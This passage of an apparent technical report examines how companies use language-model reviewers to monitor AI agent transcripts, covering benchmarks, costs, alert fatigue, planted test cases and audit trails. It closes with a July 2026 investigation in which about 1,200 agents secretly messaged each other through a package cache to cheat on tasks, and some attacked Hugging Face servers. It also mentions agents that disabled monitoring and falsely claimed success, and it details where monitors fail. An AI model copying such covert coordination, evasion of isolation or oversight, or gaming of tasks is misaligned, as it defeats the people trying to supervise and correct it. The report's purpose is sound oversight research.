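TPR is the detection rate, FPR is the false-positive rate, C is the average number of tokens per run, C₀ is that average before tuning, and λ, set to 0.1 here, is the weight given to token use. On the tuning runs, the score started at 0.475 − 0.050 − 0.1, or 0.325. After five rounds, it was 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × (15.7 ÷ 34.3), or 0.829.

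The formula gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a percentage point of detection. If two of a fleet's 2,000 daily runs are harmful, an extra point of false positives adds 20 false alarms a day, while an extra point of detection catches one more harmful run every 50 days. A company would need to set its own weights before using the method.

The results on the test set were:

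| Configuration | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action reviewed | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47.8k |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34.0k |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14.6k |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full review and halved the false positives, but selection missed some harmful runs.

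The untuned gate passed on about four-fifths as many actions as full review but led to fewer than half as many detections, so its choice of actions is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Tuning also rewrote the reviewer's instructions, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which instructions the full review used. The rise from 37.0% to 72.8% is therefore evidence for tuning the rules and instructions together, not for tuning the gate rules alone.

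Tuning had an inconsistent effect on false positives. On a separate validation set with 33 harmless runs, it doubled them from four (12.1%) to eight (24.2%). On the 68 harmless test runs, they fell from nine to four (5.9%). The validation result is more surprising because 32 of that set's 51 tasks also appeared in the tuning data. With so few harmless test runs, the 95% interval around the 5.9% rate runs from about 2% to 14%, which is too wide for a company to plan its staffing around.

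Anthropic's safety filters rejected 15 of the 347 review requests in the tuned configuration, apparently because the transcripts contained harmful material. In one case, the task asked for screenshots "silently", and the filter stopped rejecting it only when the team removed that word. Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as a flag, and 14 of the tuned gate's 59 detections were based only on refusals. Without such detections, the gate's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and full review's as low as 64.2%. Treating a refusal as a flag is a sensible precaution, but the person who receives the flag gets no explanation or cited events.

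The choice of runs probably made the task easier. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which two labels agreed, one from a check of the final state and one from a GPT-4.1 judge, so the test is likely to be missing harmful runs that language models tend to overlook. They also left out runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe but did not complete it. More than half of the test runs were harmful, and the agents were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

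The same team ran two simulated multi-agent attacks, in which an agent tried to obtain a secret key or have a database destroyed. The reviewer caught all 20 attack runs and flagged none of the 20 harmless ones, both with and without the gate, and the gate cut token use by more than 80%. Most of the saving came from harmless runs that almost never triggered the gate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they still need to test harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which would be common at a real company.

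### The cost for a fleet

At the Purdue rates, the illustrative company's 2,000 daily runs would use 95.6 million tokens with full review and 29.2 million with the tuned gate. At an assumed average price of $3 per million tokens, that is about $287 or $88 a day. These estimates are probably too low, because the benchmark runs needed only about eight reviews each. With 20 tool calls a run, as assumed earlier, full review would use about 235 million tokens a day. Gated review would use about 72 million if the gate selected the same share of actions.

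Even the higher figure is only about $700 a day, so the company could afford to review everything. The saving matters more for a fleet a hundred times larger. A gate is also useful when an agent would otherwise have to wait for a verdict before each action, because it lets most actions go ahead without one.

AI developers face the same choice at a much larger scale. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, at first added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and sending only the riskier part to the more expensive analysis. If the light check used no computing power and the expensive analysis used as much as before, at most about 4% of traffic could reach the expensive analysis. The tuned gate at Purdue sent the reviewer about 29% as many actions as under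 full review. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's classifiers check model output, while the Purdue reviewer assesses actions in the context of a run. Srikumar and Nguyen also do not give the number of alerts or the share that people followed up, so their account does not show how well the cheaper system detects violations.

Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents, which write code and act on company systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". Some developers have also let outsiders attack their monitors. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published early lessons from such tests on leading AI companies' internal monitors, according to AISI's list of its work.

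### Tools for large collections of transcripts

Early on, organisations that test AI models had more transcripts than people could read. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models to review transcripts for cheating in its tests because, it says, reading every one by hand was infeasible. METR's investigators also used AI agents to analyse the records of the July 2026 attack.

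Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the software company Meridian Labs, can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. Users write scanners, functions that take part of a transcript and return a structured result by matching patterns or asking a language model. Its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, describes importing transcripts from monitoring platforms such as LangSmith and comparing results with human labels. The tool also handles compaction, in which a harness replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

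Dubois and colleagues wanted to know how often agents refused cybersecurity tasks. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from an honest attempt to a complete refusal. On 400 samples, the model reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused, and it chose the right category 99% of the time.

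That is close to perfect, but refusal is a fairly clear-cut behaviour, and a single researcher supplied the correct labels. The guide also names GPT-5 as the model under test in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. After looking at the results, the team widened one category to cover agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, and compared the scanner with the same validation set again. A score from the second comparison could be too high because the team had adjusted the definition to fit those samples. A company could avoid this by keeping a second labelled set unused until it has finished changing the instructions.

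Docent, from the research lab Transluce, separates reading transcripts from grouping the findings. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example in which a model reads each transcript and reports whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist. A later step groups the reports by cause. Transluce also lets users refine a vague term such as "cheating" into a detailed decision procedure and record human judgements.

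Transluce's *Search and clustering* suggests having a coding agent write an analysis plan, which is a sequence of queries and reading steps with their prompts and outputs. The lab no longer recommends its older search-and-group function as the main way of working. An analysis plan suits an audit trail better than a series of interactive searches because an auditor can inspect and repeat each step.

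Anthropic's Clio, a precursor from 2024, analysed ordinary chatbot conversations. A language model summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and a model described the groups. This approach is good at showing what a system is commonly used for, but two harmful runs among 2,000 are unlikely to form a group of their own. AISI has since introduced Transect, an open-source tool that it says helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

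### Tests of reviewer reliability

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 harmful samples, each paired with a harmless one for the same task. The harmful samples covered three categories: breaking safety or permission rules, giving a wrong answer because of a hint or bias in the question, and exploiting a loophole in the task. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), although some models did worse than others on both measures.

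Asking the reviewer to quote evidence reduced misses for broken safety and permission rules, but false alarms rose sharply. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers over-interpreted text that was easy to quote. Quoting helped little with answers swayed by a hint, where the evidence may be spread across the whole text. Dubois and colleagues recommend citations because they reduce false claims. This is compatible with the rise in false alarms, since requiring evidence can stop a reviewer from inventing a passage but still encourage it to read too much into a real one.

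Training a small model for the task also had limited success. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples of unsafe code, which cut its miss rate for that fault from 59% to zero. But its miss rate for loophole exploits in code rose from 49% to 86%. Training on all 153,581 examples still left that rate at 70%. A company that trains a reviewer on its past incidents could similarly make it worse at recognising new ones.

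Most of these samples were answers to questions, pieces of code or reasoning problems, which are simpler to judge than a 150-event run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) used runs by agents that operate a phone, and reviewers mistook success for failure, or the reverse, in 9% to 24% of them.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how easily a test can overstate a reviewer's ability. He built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the correct procedure, then made copies of its runs with exactly one fault in each. This gave him 300 faulty runs that he could compare with the clean runs they came from. The reviewers were two open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with eight billion:

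| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, shown only the request and the final reply | 61% | 33% |
| Qwen, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| Qwen, majority of three readings of every step | 84% | 1% |
| Llama, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |
| Eight fixed rules, no language model | 67% | 0% |

Llama's 99% is worthless because Llama also flagged every clean run. The first row is more misleading, because four of the six types of fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. When Qwen saw only the request and reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because their text was identical. When told to check every step, Qwen flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

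Qwen usually missed one type of fault, an invented promise in the reply to the customer. Mohammadi used four such promises, and the step-by-step reviewer flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. The reviewer's instructions matter as well as its access to the steps. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the gap between Qwen's flag rates on faulty and clean runs was 100 percentage points when it had to check each step, but 69 when it saw every step and had to judge only the reply.

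The faults in Mohammadi's study are artificial, and the models it tested are well behind current ones, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The method still applies, so the illustrative company could copy a harmless run, change one event, submit both versions and count how often the reviewer flags only the altered one.

### Context that the reviewer loses

Reviewers that work well on short transcripts can fail on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven reviewers that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict this. A company therefore has to test its reviewer on sessions as long as those its agents produce.

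*The Oversight Gap* also included sessions in which nothing in the transcript distinguished harmful sessions from harmless ones. Accuracy on these stayed at about 50% at every length, so a better model would not have helped. Telling them apart requires another field in the event record or a log from another system.

The reviewing model can also receive an incomplete transcript. To save tokens, the Purdue system passes on only the most recent records and shortens ordinary tool output, such as web pages. It keeps the task description and all text written by agents. If an attacker's instruction is near the end of a long web page, the reviewer may see the agent's strange action but not the instruction that caused it.

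Breaches that depend on several turns need particular attention. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines agents that carry out customer transactions, separates missed defects that are confined to one turn from those that depend on earlier turns. Dividing transcripts can make the second group harder to find. Dubois and colleagues still recommend it, but they list the effect of length on reliability as an open question. Until there is better evidence, the company could plant the same fault near the start, middle and end of a test run and compare the results.

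Reviewers can also overlook small details in the text they receive. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several errors that reviewers make when comparing two runs, including favoring the longer run, missing a call to a tool that does not exist, and missing a wrong value in a tool call. Ordinary software can check for both kinds of tool-call error if the company has a list of its tools and permitted values.

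### Verdicts that change between readings

A language model can give different verdicts on the same transcript even when the prompt stays the same. When Mohammadi repeated his reply-only test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the flag rate on the faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A company that updates such software could therefore see alerts fall sharply while its agents behave as before. It should store each verdict with the versions of the model, the instructions and the software, and repeat its tests after any change.

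In Mohammadi's test, taking the majority verdict of three readings cost more than a single reading and gave no measurable improvement. *Catching One in Five* cites work from 2024 that found the same for errors in single answers. Voting helps only with errors that vary at random between readings. If a reviewer misses 30% of harmful runs independently at each reading, a majority of three misses about 22%, but if it misses the same 30% every time, the majority still misses 30%.

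Repeated readings are more useful for finding unclear cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest comparing results from several models, or from language models and fixed rules, and sending disagreements to a person. The example company could use some of its 25 daily reviews for these disagreements.

### Reviewers that follow the agent's account

A model reviewing a transcript may respond to the instructions, goals and claims of success in it instead of assessing them. Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner at first sometimes began to solve the cybersecurity task itself, which they fixed by making the context clear in the prompt. That may not be enough when an attacker has written part of the transcript to influence the reviewer. The Purdue team leaves the study of attackers who adapt to the monitor to future work.

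Language-model reviewers may also accept an agent's claim that it has finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined more than 11,000 runs on two benchmarks for cases where the agent claimed success but the system's final state showed a failure. On one benchmark, such cases made up 3% to 48% of failures, depending on the setting. The reviewers were poor at finding them. Simple classifiers that score a text by its words found four to eight times more false claims than the best reviewer for the same amount of human reading, and ran 3,300 times faster.

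Such a classifier needs labelled training examples from the same setting, and it could miss an agent that phrases its claims differently. The paper therefore recommends using classifiers to decide what people read first, and comparing the transcript directly with the final state when more is at stake. For the email agent, this means comparing the transcript with the mail gateway's log, as described earlier.

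### Errors shared with the agent

If the same model, or a closely related one, runs the agent and reviews its transcripts, the agent and the reviewer may make the same mistake. For example, if the agent misses that "our only dental client in Ashby" identifies a person, the reviewer may miss it too. Dubois and colleagues cite several studies in which models favoured their own output or that of similar models, and they advise measuring this bias on each dataset because it varies.

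The usual remedy is to use a reviewer from a different developer, but models from different developers can still make similar errors. Using a different method is a stronger safeguard. Mohammadi's eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types but missed every use of a wrong tool and every invented promise. The step-by-step reviewer caught every use of a wrong tool, but combining the two methods would still have missed most of the invented promises.

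A company that reads only flagged runs will not discover what its model reviewer consistently misses, so Dubois and colleagues advise also checking a sample of the runs that the reviewer passed. At the illustrative company, the randomly chosen runs among the daily 25 can serve this purpose, provided the people reading them do not see the model's verdict first.

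## False alarms, missed cases and the limits of the review queue

On the Purdue benchmark, where more than half of the runs were harmful, 94% of the flags from the language-model reviewer with the tuned gate were correct. At the illustrative company, where perhaps two of the 2,000 daily runs are harmful, about 99% of the reviewer's flags would be false alarms, even with the same error rates.

### Precision when harm is rare

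Precision, the share of flagged runs that are in fact harmful, depends on the detection rate d, the false-positive rate f and the prevalence p:

precision = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of all runs that are both harmful and flagged. The bottom adds the harmless runs that the model flags by mistake. With the benchmark rates of 72.8% and 5.9%, and two harmful runs in 2,000:

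0.728 × 0.001 ÷ (0.728 × 0.001 + 0.059 × 0.999) = 1.2%

Each day, on average, the model flags 1.5 of the two harmful runs and 118 of the 1,998 harmless ones. The four human reviewers receive about 119 flags, nearly five times the 25 runs they can read, so 79% of the flags get no decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alerts, calls this share the uninvestigated rate. It credits Axelsson with formalising the underlying problem, which is that even a highly accurate detector produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare.

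The table applies other rates to the same fleet. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flags a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action reviewed | 81.5% | 11.8% | 237 | 0.7% |
| Tuned gate, validation runs | 78.0% | 24.2% | 485 | 0.3% |
| Tuned gate, test runs | 72.8% | 5.9% | 119 | 1.2% |
| The same, without counting "suspicious" verdicts | 63.0% | 4.4% | 89 | 1.4% |
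| Flags match reading capacity | 72.8% | 1.2% | 25 | 5.8% |
| Very few false alarms | 72.8% | 0.1% | 3 | 42% |

The company could afford to have the model review every action, but this would double the number of flags and catch only one more harmful run every six days. The fourth row comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues ignored "suspicious" verdicts. Doing the same at the company would remove 30 flags a day but miss one more harmful run every five days.

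For the flags to fit in the review queue, the false-positive rate would have to fall to (25 − 1.5) ÷ 1,998, or about 1.2%, a fifth of the benchmark rate. Reviewing those flagged runs would take all the team's reading time. If the company reserves five of the 25 places for randomly chosen runs, the rate has to fall to 0.9%.

The company can estimate its own false-positive rate without labeling any runs. Almost all its runs are harmless, so the share that the model flags is close to the false-positive rate. The detection rate is much harder to measure.

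### Setting the threshold from reading capacity

A company can adjust the number of flags if the model gives each run a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It can take last month's 60,000 scores and set the threshold at the score that 1% of runs exceed. This produces about 20 flags a day and leaves five places in the daily review queue for runs chosen at random.

A stricter threshold will miss some harmful runs that the model used to flag, but reviewers also miss harmful runs when there are too many flags to read. If the team reads 25 of the 119 flags at random, it finds 0.3 harmful runs a day, or 15% of the total. A threshold that produces only 25 flags is better if the model still detects more than 15% of harmful runs. Either approach is likely to find more than reading 25 of the 2,000 runs at random, which finds 1.25% of the harmful ones.

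Reading capacity also depends on how much of each run reviewers must read. The figure of 25 runs a day assumes that they read each one in full, which takes about 75 minutes. If the model cites the relevant events and a first look takes five minutes, the team could check all 119 flags in ten hours and still have time that day for about 17 full readings. Flags that rest only on a provider's refusal would still need a full reading.

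Review capacity alone should not determine how much harm the company accepts. If too many wrong payments are missed at the threshold its current readers can handle, the company can hire more readers or have the gateway hold large payments until a person approves them.

### When flags arrive faster than people read them

If the company keeps all 119 flags and reads them in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 94 a day. After 30 days it contains about 2,830 flags, which would take 113 days to read. From about the eighth day, new flags wait more than 30 days, so the deletion schedule described earlier could remove a run's content before anyone reads it. An open flag should therefore suspend deletion of that run's content.

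A review team that normally keeps up with its queue can still take months to clear a surge. For example, a team that can read 25 flags a day and typically receives 20 has time for five more. If a faulty prompt adds 500 flags, the team will need 100 days to clear them.

AI developers have the same problem on a far larger scale. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's figures, in which automated monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. Software filters and summarises the flags first. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, but with enough agents even a low rate can produce more flags than people can read. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags, reading them at 50 a week would take almost two years, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could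 speed up in an emergency.

An agent can keep running long after a person starts reviewing its flag. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A company should measure the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy.

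If flags keep arriving faster than reviewers can read them, the company has to raise the threshold, add readers or run fewer agents, because changing the reading order won't remove the excess. To read all 119 flagged runs in full, it would need about 19 reviewers. It could also configure the gateway to suspend an agent's access to the payment tool when unread flags about that agent's payments exceed one day's reading. If the company decides not to read old flags, it should close them as "expired unread", because closing them as harmless would falsify the record.

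### Which flags to read first

A less probable breach can be more urgent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a £50,000 payment went to the wrong account, and a 30% chance that an email promised a £500 refund by mistake. The expected losses are £1,000 and £150, so the team should review the payment first, especially if the bank can still cancel it. A model's score of 30 out of 100 does not mean a 30% chance of harm. To estimate the chance, the company has to check what share of flags with similar scores turned out to be real, and the estimate will be rough for a long time because there are so few real cases.

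Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a method for ranking security alerts. It scores each alert by its severity, how many surrounding alerts affect the same machine, how many different rules they come from, how rare the alert type is and whether it recurs at regular intervals. Analysts read down the ranked list until they run out of time, so nobody has to choose a fixed threshold.

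Across eight datasets, the combined ranking reached an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. In a dataset with 44 true and 9,142 false alerts, the top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of the true ones, while the top tenth by severity contained an average of 28.6. About 95% of the alerts in the combined ranking's top tenth were still false, so ranking shortens the search but reviewers still have to check each alert.

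The score of 0.92 also depends on hindsight, because by default the method ranks each alert using both earlier and later ones. When it used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity alone. The illustrative company could still use the full method for a nightly ranking, but not to decide whether to stop an agent mid-run. The attacks were simulated, mostly in test environments, and tended to set off several rules in a short time, but an agent that discloses a customer's data in one email may set off only one rule.

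Duplicate flags waste reading time. In the one real company network that Uetz and colleagues studied, six rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week on 44 servers. Grouping them by rule and server would leave at most 264 groups. Useful ways to group agent flags include by rule, by agent version and by recipient.

Closing a whole group of similar runs after reading only one is risky. If one run in a group of 60 is harmful, a reviewer who opens one at random has a 98% chance of missing it. The team should check the short records of the whole group for differences in recipient, data or amount, then read several runs in full.

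Teams often suppress a type of alert permanently after a series of false alarms. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such suppressions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. The company can limit this by giving each suppression an owner, a reason and an expiry date. It should also keep reading a small random sample of the suppressed alerts.

### People who see mostly false alarms

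At a precision of 1.2%, reviewers close about 80 false alarms for every real case. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98.8% of the time, so the company cannot judge reviewers by how often they are right.

Security teams call it alert fatigue when false alarms overwhelm analysts, who then miss real attacks. Figures quoted for it should be read with care. Srikumar and Nguyen write that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout, but they do not describe the survey behind the number. A 2022 USENIX Security paper has "99% false positives" in its title, but it is a qualitative study of analysts' perspectives, so the figure should not be treated as a measured error rate. Uetz and colleagues measured how well their method ordered alerts but did not test analysts, so their study does not show whether a better order would reduce fatigue.

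People may also defer to the model. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 trial at Anthropic by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin on research decisions, in which each AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not say how often people chose the same options without an agent's influence, so the size of the effect is unclear. Choosing between research options also differs from judging a flagged run, but the result is a good reason to test whether a model's explanation sways reviewers. The illustrative company could hide the model's verdict and explanation for a random half of the flags and compare reviewers' decisions with and without them.

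### Sampling the runs that the model passed

Dubois and colleagues advise checking a sample of the runs that the model passed. Lawyers already do something similar when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents that the software set aside as irrelevant, and the share that turns out to be relevant is called the elusion rate.

At the illustrative company, the model leaves 1,881 runs a day unflagged. If people read 300 of these at random and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%, on the share that are harmful, so up to about 19 of that day's unflagged runs may still be harmful. An exact calculation gives 17, because the sample covers almost a sixth of the runs. Reading the 300 would take the whole team 12 days.

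A clean sample of 300 is a weak check on a model that should miss only about one harmful run every two days. It cannot rule out that the model misses 19 harmful runs a day and catches 1.5, a detection rate of 7%. Lowering the upper bound on misses to one every two days would take about 10,400 clean readings, which would use the team's entire capacity for more than a year.

A useless reviewer can also have a low elusion rate. If the model flagged nothing, only 0.1% of the unflagged runs would be harmful. Like any random sample, the test is better at exposing common failures than rare ones. If the model overlooked a fault in 2% of the runs it passed, a sample of 300 of those runs would include at least one faulty run 99.8% of the time.

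The sample also has to come from a complete list of runs. After several incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for other cases but left out a set in which the models also had internet access. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR, it came across this set and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. No random sample of the transcripts in the original search, however large, could have revealed the fourth incident. The illustrative company should therefore draw its sample from the gateway's list of runs instead of the model's list of verdicts.

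### Planted cases

The company can measure detection without waiting for real harm by using planted cases, which are harmful runs it constructs and mixes in with real ones. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reports in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with constructed attack transcripts. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often they pass the later filters and reach a person.

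A company may catch far fewer harmful runs than its model flags. Suppose the illustrative company plants 100 harmful runs over several months. The model flags 73, of which 40 rank high enough for someone to read them, and the readers recognise 32 as harmful. The company's detection rate is then 32%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 42%, while the model's is 73%. GovAI recommends publishing the share that reaches human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

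Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to test the people who review the flags along with the software, and point to precedents. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiner already knows. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures into real agent transcripts, but they know of no published test of such reviewers.

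Results from planted cases are weak evidence of how well a model detects real harm unless the cases resemble it. A company can only plant harms that it has thought of, and it may give them clearer clues than a real incident would leave. Comparing the model's flags with employees' reports does not solve this, because employees may catch only the obvious cases. GovAI points out this limit, which applies even though OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. People and models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect results from planted cases to overstate how well real harm is detected.

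An auditor should keep the list of planted runs until the team has closed them. The company must then mark them in the audit trail, or a later investigator could mistake a test for a real breach. The runs also need simulated tools, so a planted leak does not send anyone's data to a real address.

### What the trail must record about the review

The review itself needs an audit trail. Suppose the model flagged the email that disclosed private data, but the team had not read the flag when the recipient complained. An invented review record for that run could contain the following:

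| Field | Value | What an investigator can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | Versions of the model, instructions and software | Which test results apply |
| Input | R1 to R5, with a hash; nothing shortened | Whether the model had the evidence |
| Verdict | Breach of P1, score 71 | Whether the model caught the problem |
| Queue | Threshold 60, rank 31 of 119 | Why nobody read the flag that day |
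| Reason for reading | Complaint, not flag or random draw | Whether the run belongs in an estimate |
| Human decision | Employee 31 confirmed the breach the next day | Who closed the flag, and when |
| Reason for decision | The email identified the customer | Whether the decision was sound |
| Follow-up | Customer notified, agent suspended | Whether anyone acted |

This record would show that the model had detected the breach but the company had too few readers, so a different model would not have helped.

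"False positive" is too vague a reason to record for a false alarm. If the model misread the email, the company should change the model or its instructions. If the model read the email correctly but had no record that the customer had agreed to be named, the company should supply that record.

Every run needs a review status, including runs that no model or person examined. "Passed by the model", "not selected by the gate", "refused by the provider" and "reviewer unavailable" should be separate values. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case without such a record. A setting meant only for internal use switched off blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the flagged traffic. When Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the messages from that period, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's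 own teams. A nightly query for runs without a review status would expose this kind of gap within a day, provided the list of runs comes from a separate system.

If software can close flags, the trail should count those closures separately from human ones, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. They also cite an OpenAI report from October 2026 about agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The review records should therefore be kept, like the event records, in a store that neither the agents nor the staff who run them can alter.

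## How investigators read the records of 1,200 agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the internal service from which they installed software packages. Many had tasks with no valid solution, and they used the messages to work out how to cheat. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

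OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August, and METR published their account on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Their account describes the data, methods and mistakes in enough detail to judge how well the records supported an investigation.

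### From 20 million entries to 1,300 transcripts

The agents wrote each message as the name of a directory in Artifactory's cache. They usually started the name with "zz", probably because their listing tool sorted names in reverse alphabetical order and so showed these first. This habit gave the investigators an easy way to separate messages from other entries:

| Material | Amount | Selection |
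| --- | --- | --- |
| All entries in the main board's part of the cache | about 20 million | OpenAI copied them on 20 July |
| Entries that start with "zz" | 1.2 million | Text match |
| Files | about 6,000 | Software rejoined and decoded fragments |
| Separate messages | about 63,000 | Software sorted the other entries by pattern |
| Transcripts | about 1,300 | OpenAI searched for agents linked to the attack or the board |

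About 87% of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had split to fit the length limit on names. Software identified 5,855 files and fully decoded 4,489 of them; the rest were incomplete or damaged. The message count depends on the sorting rules. The categories in METR's appendix add up to about 70,700 messages, but the software could not classify another 82,000 entries, most of which look like stray fragments.

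The investigators did not receive the 18.8 million entries without the prefix, but they examined a sample of them with an OpenAI researcher. They found no deliberate messages, and more than 90% of the entries in the sample were traces of agents cheating on security tasks. The filter was therefore good at finding communication but excluded a lot of evidence about what the agents had tried to do.

Each transcript contained one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. If the average was five million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and the work used about $400,000 of them.

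That is about $300 a transcript, compared with the earlier estimate of about 35 cents a run for full automated review of the illustrative fleet, whose runs are much shorter. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the assumed transcript length, one pass through all the transcripts would then take 16 minutes instead of 2 hours 40 minutes. Without the credits and the higher limit, the investigators could have read far less of the records they held.

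### The first transcripts covered less than a third of the attack

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It chose them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. A search like this works best for behaviour the company already knows about.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found transcripts for six. Six out of 15 is compatible with transcripts being findable for anywhere from 16% to 68% of such messages, so the sample could not establish whether most of the activity was missing.

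OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. After allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. By then, the investigators had submitted three drafts of their report.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July, by either of the two models involved, that contained the name of the board's location followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. An outsider can tell which transcripts this rule includes, which was much harder with the list of intrusion signs.

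### Tracing 100 messages back to their authors

The investigators tested the larger set with 100 random messages from the same week. An analysis agent searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message, and tried again by other means if the first search failed. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had posted it, but not the action itself. It could not trace the remaining message. (The rows in METR's table add up to 101, so the table may count one message twice.)

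The test measures two different things:

| What the transcripts contain | Found in the sample | 95% interval | METR's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent that wrote the message | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to almost 100% | "well over 95%" |
| The action that wrote the message | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% | "a bit over 90%" |

Both conclusions are reasonable best estimates, but the sample is too small to guarantee either. Up to about one action in seven could be missing.

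Much of the gap between the two rows comes from damaged transcripts. Three of the messages were posted between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the author's transcript ended. Two others came from an agent whose container, the isolated environment it ran in, had been reset. The reset erased recent activity from the agent's transcript and memory, but the messages stayed on the board. The agent later read them and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

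A test based on the board's messages cannot detect agents that never used the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face on its own would not match OpenAI's second search and would have no messages for the investigators to trace. Agents also communicated in other ways, such as through another part of the cache and files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. METR found nothing to contradict this but did not check it carefully.

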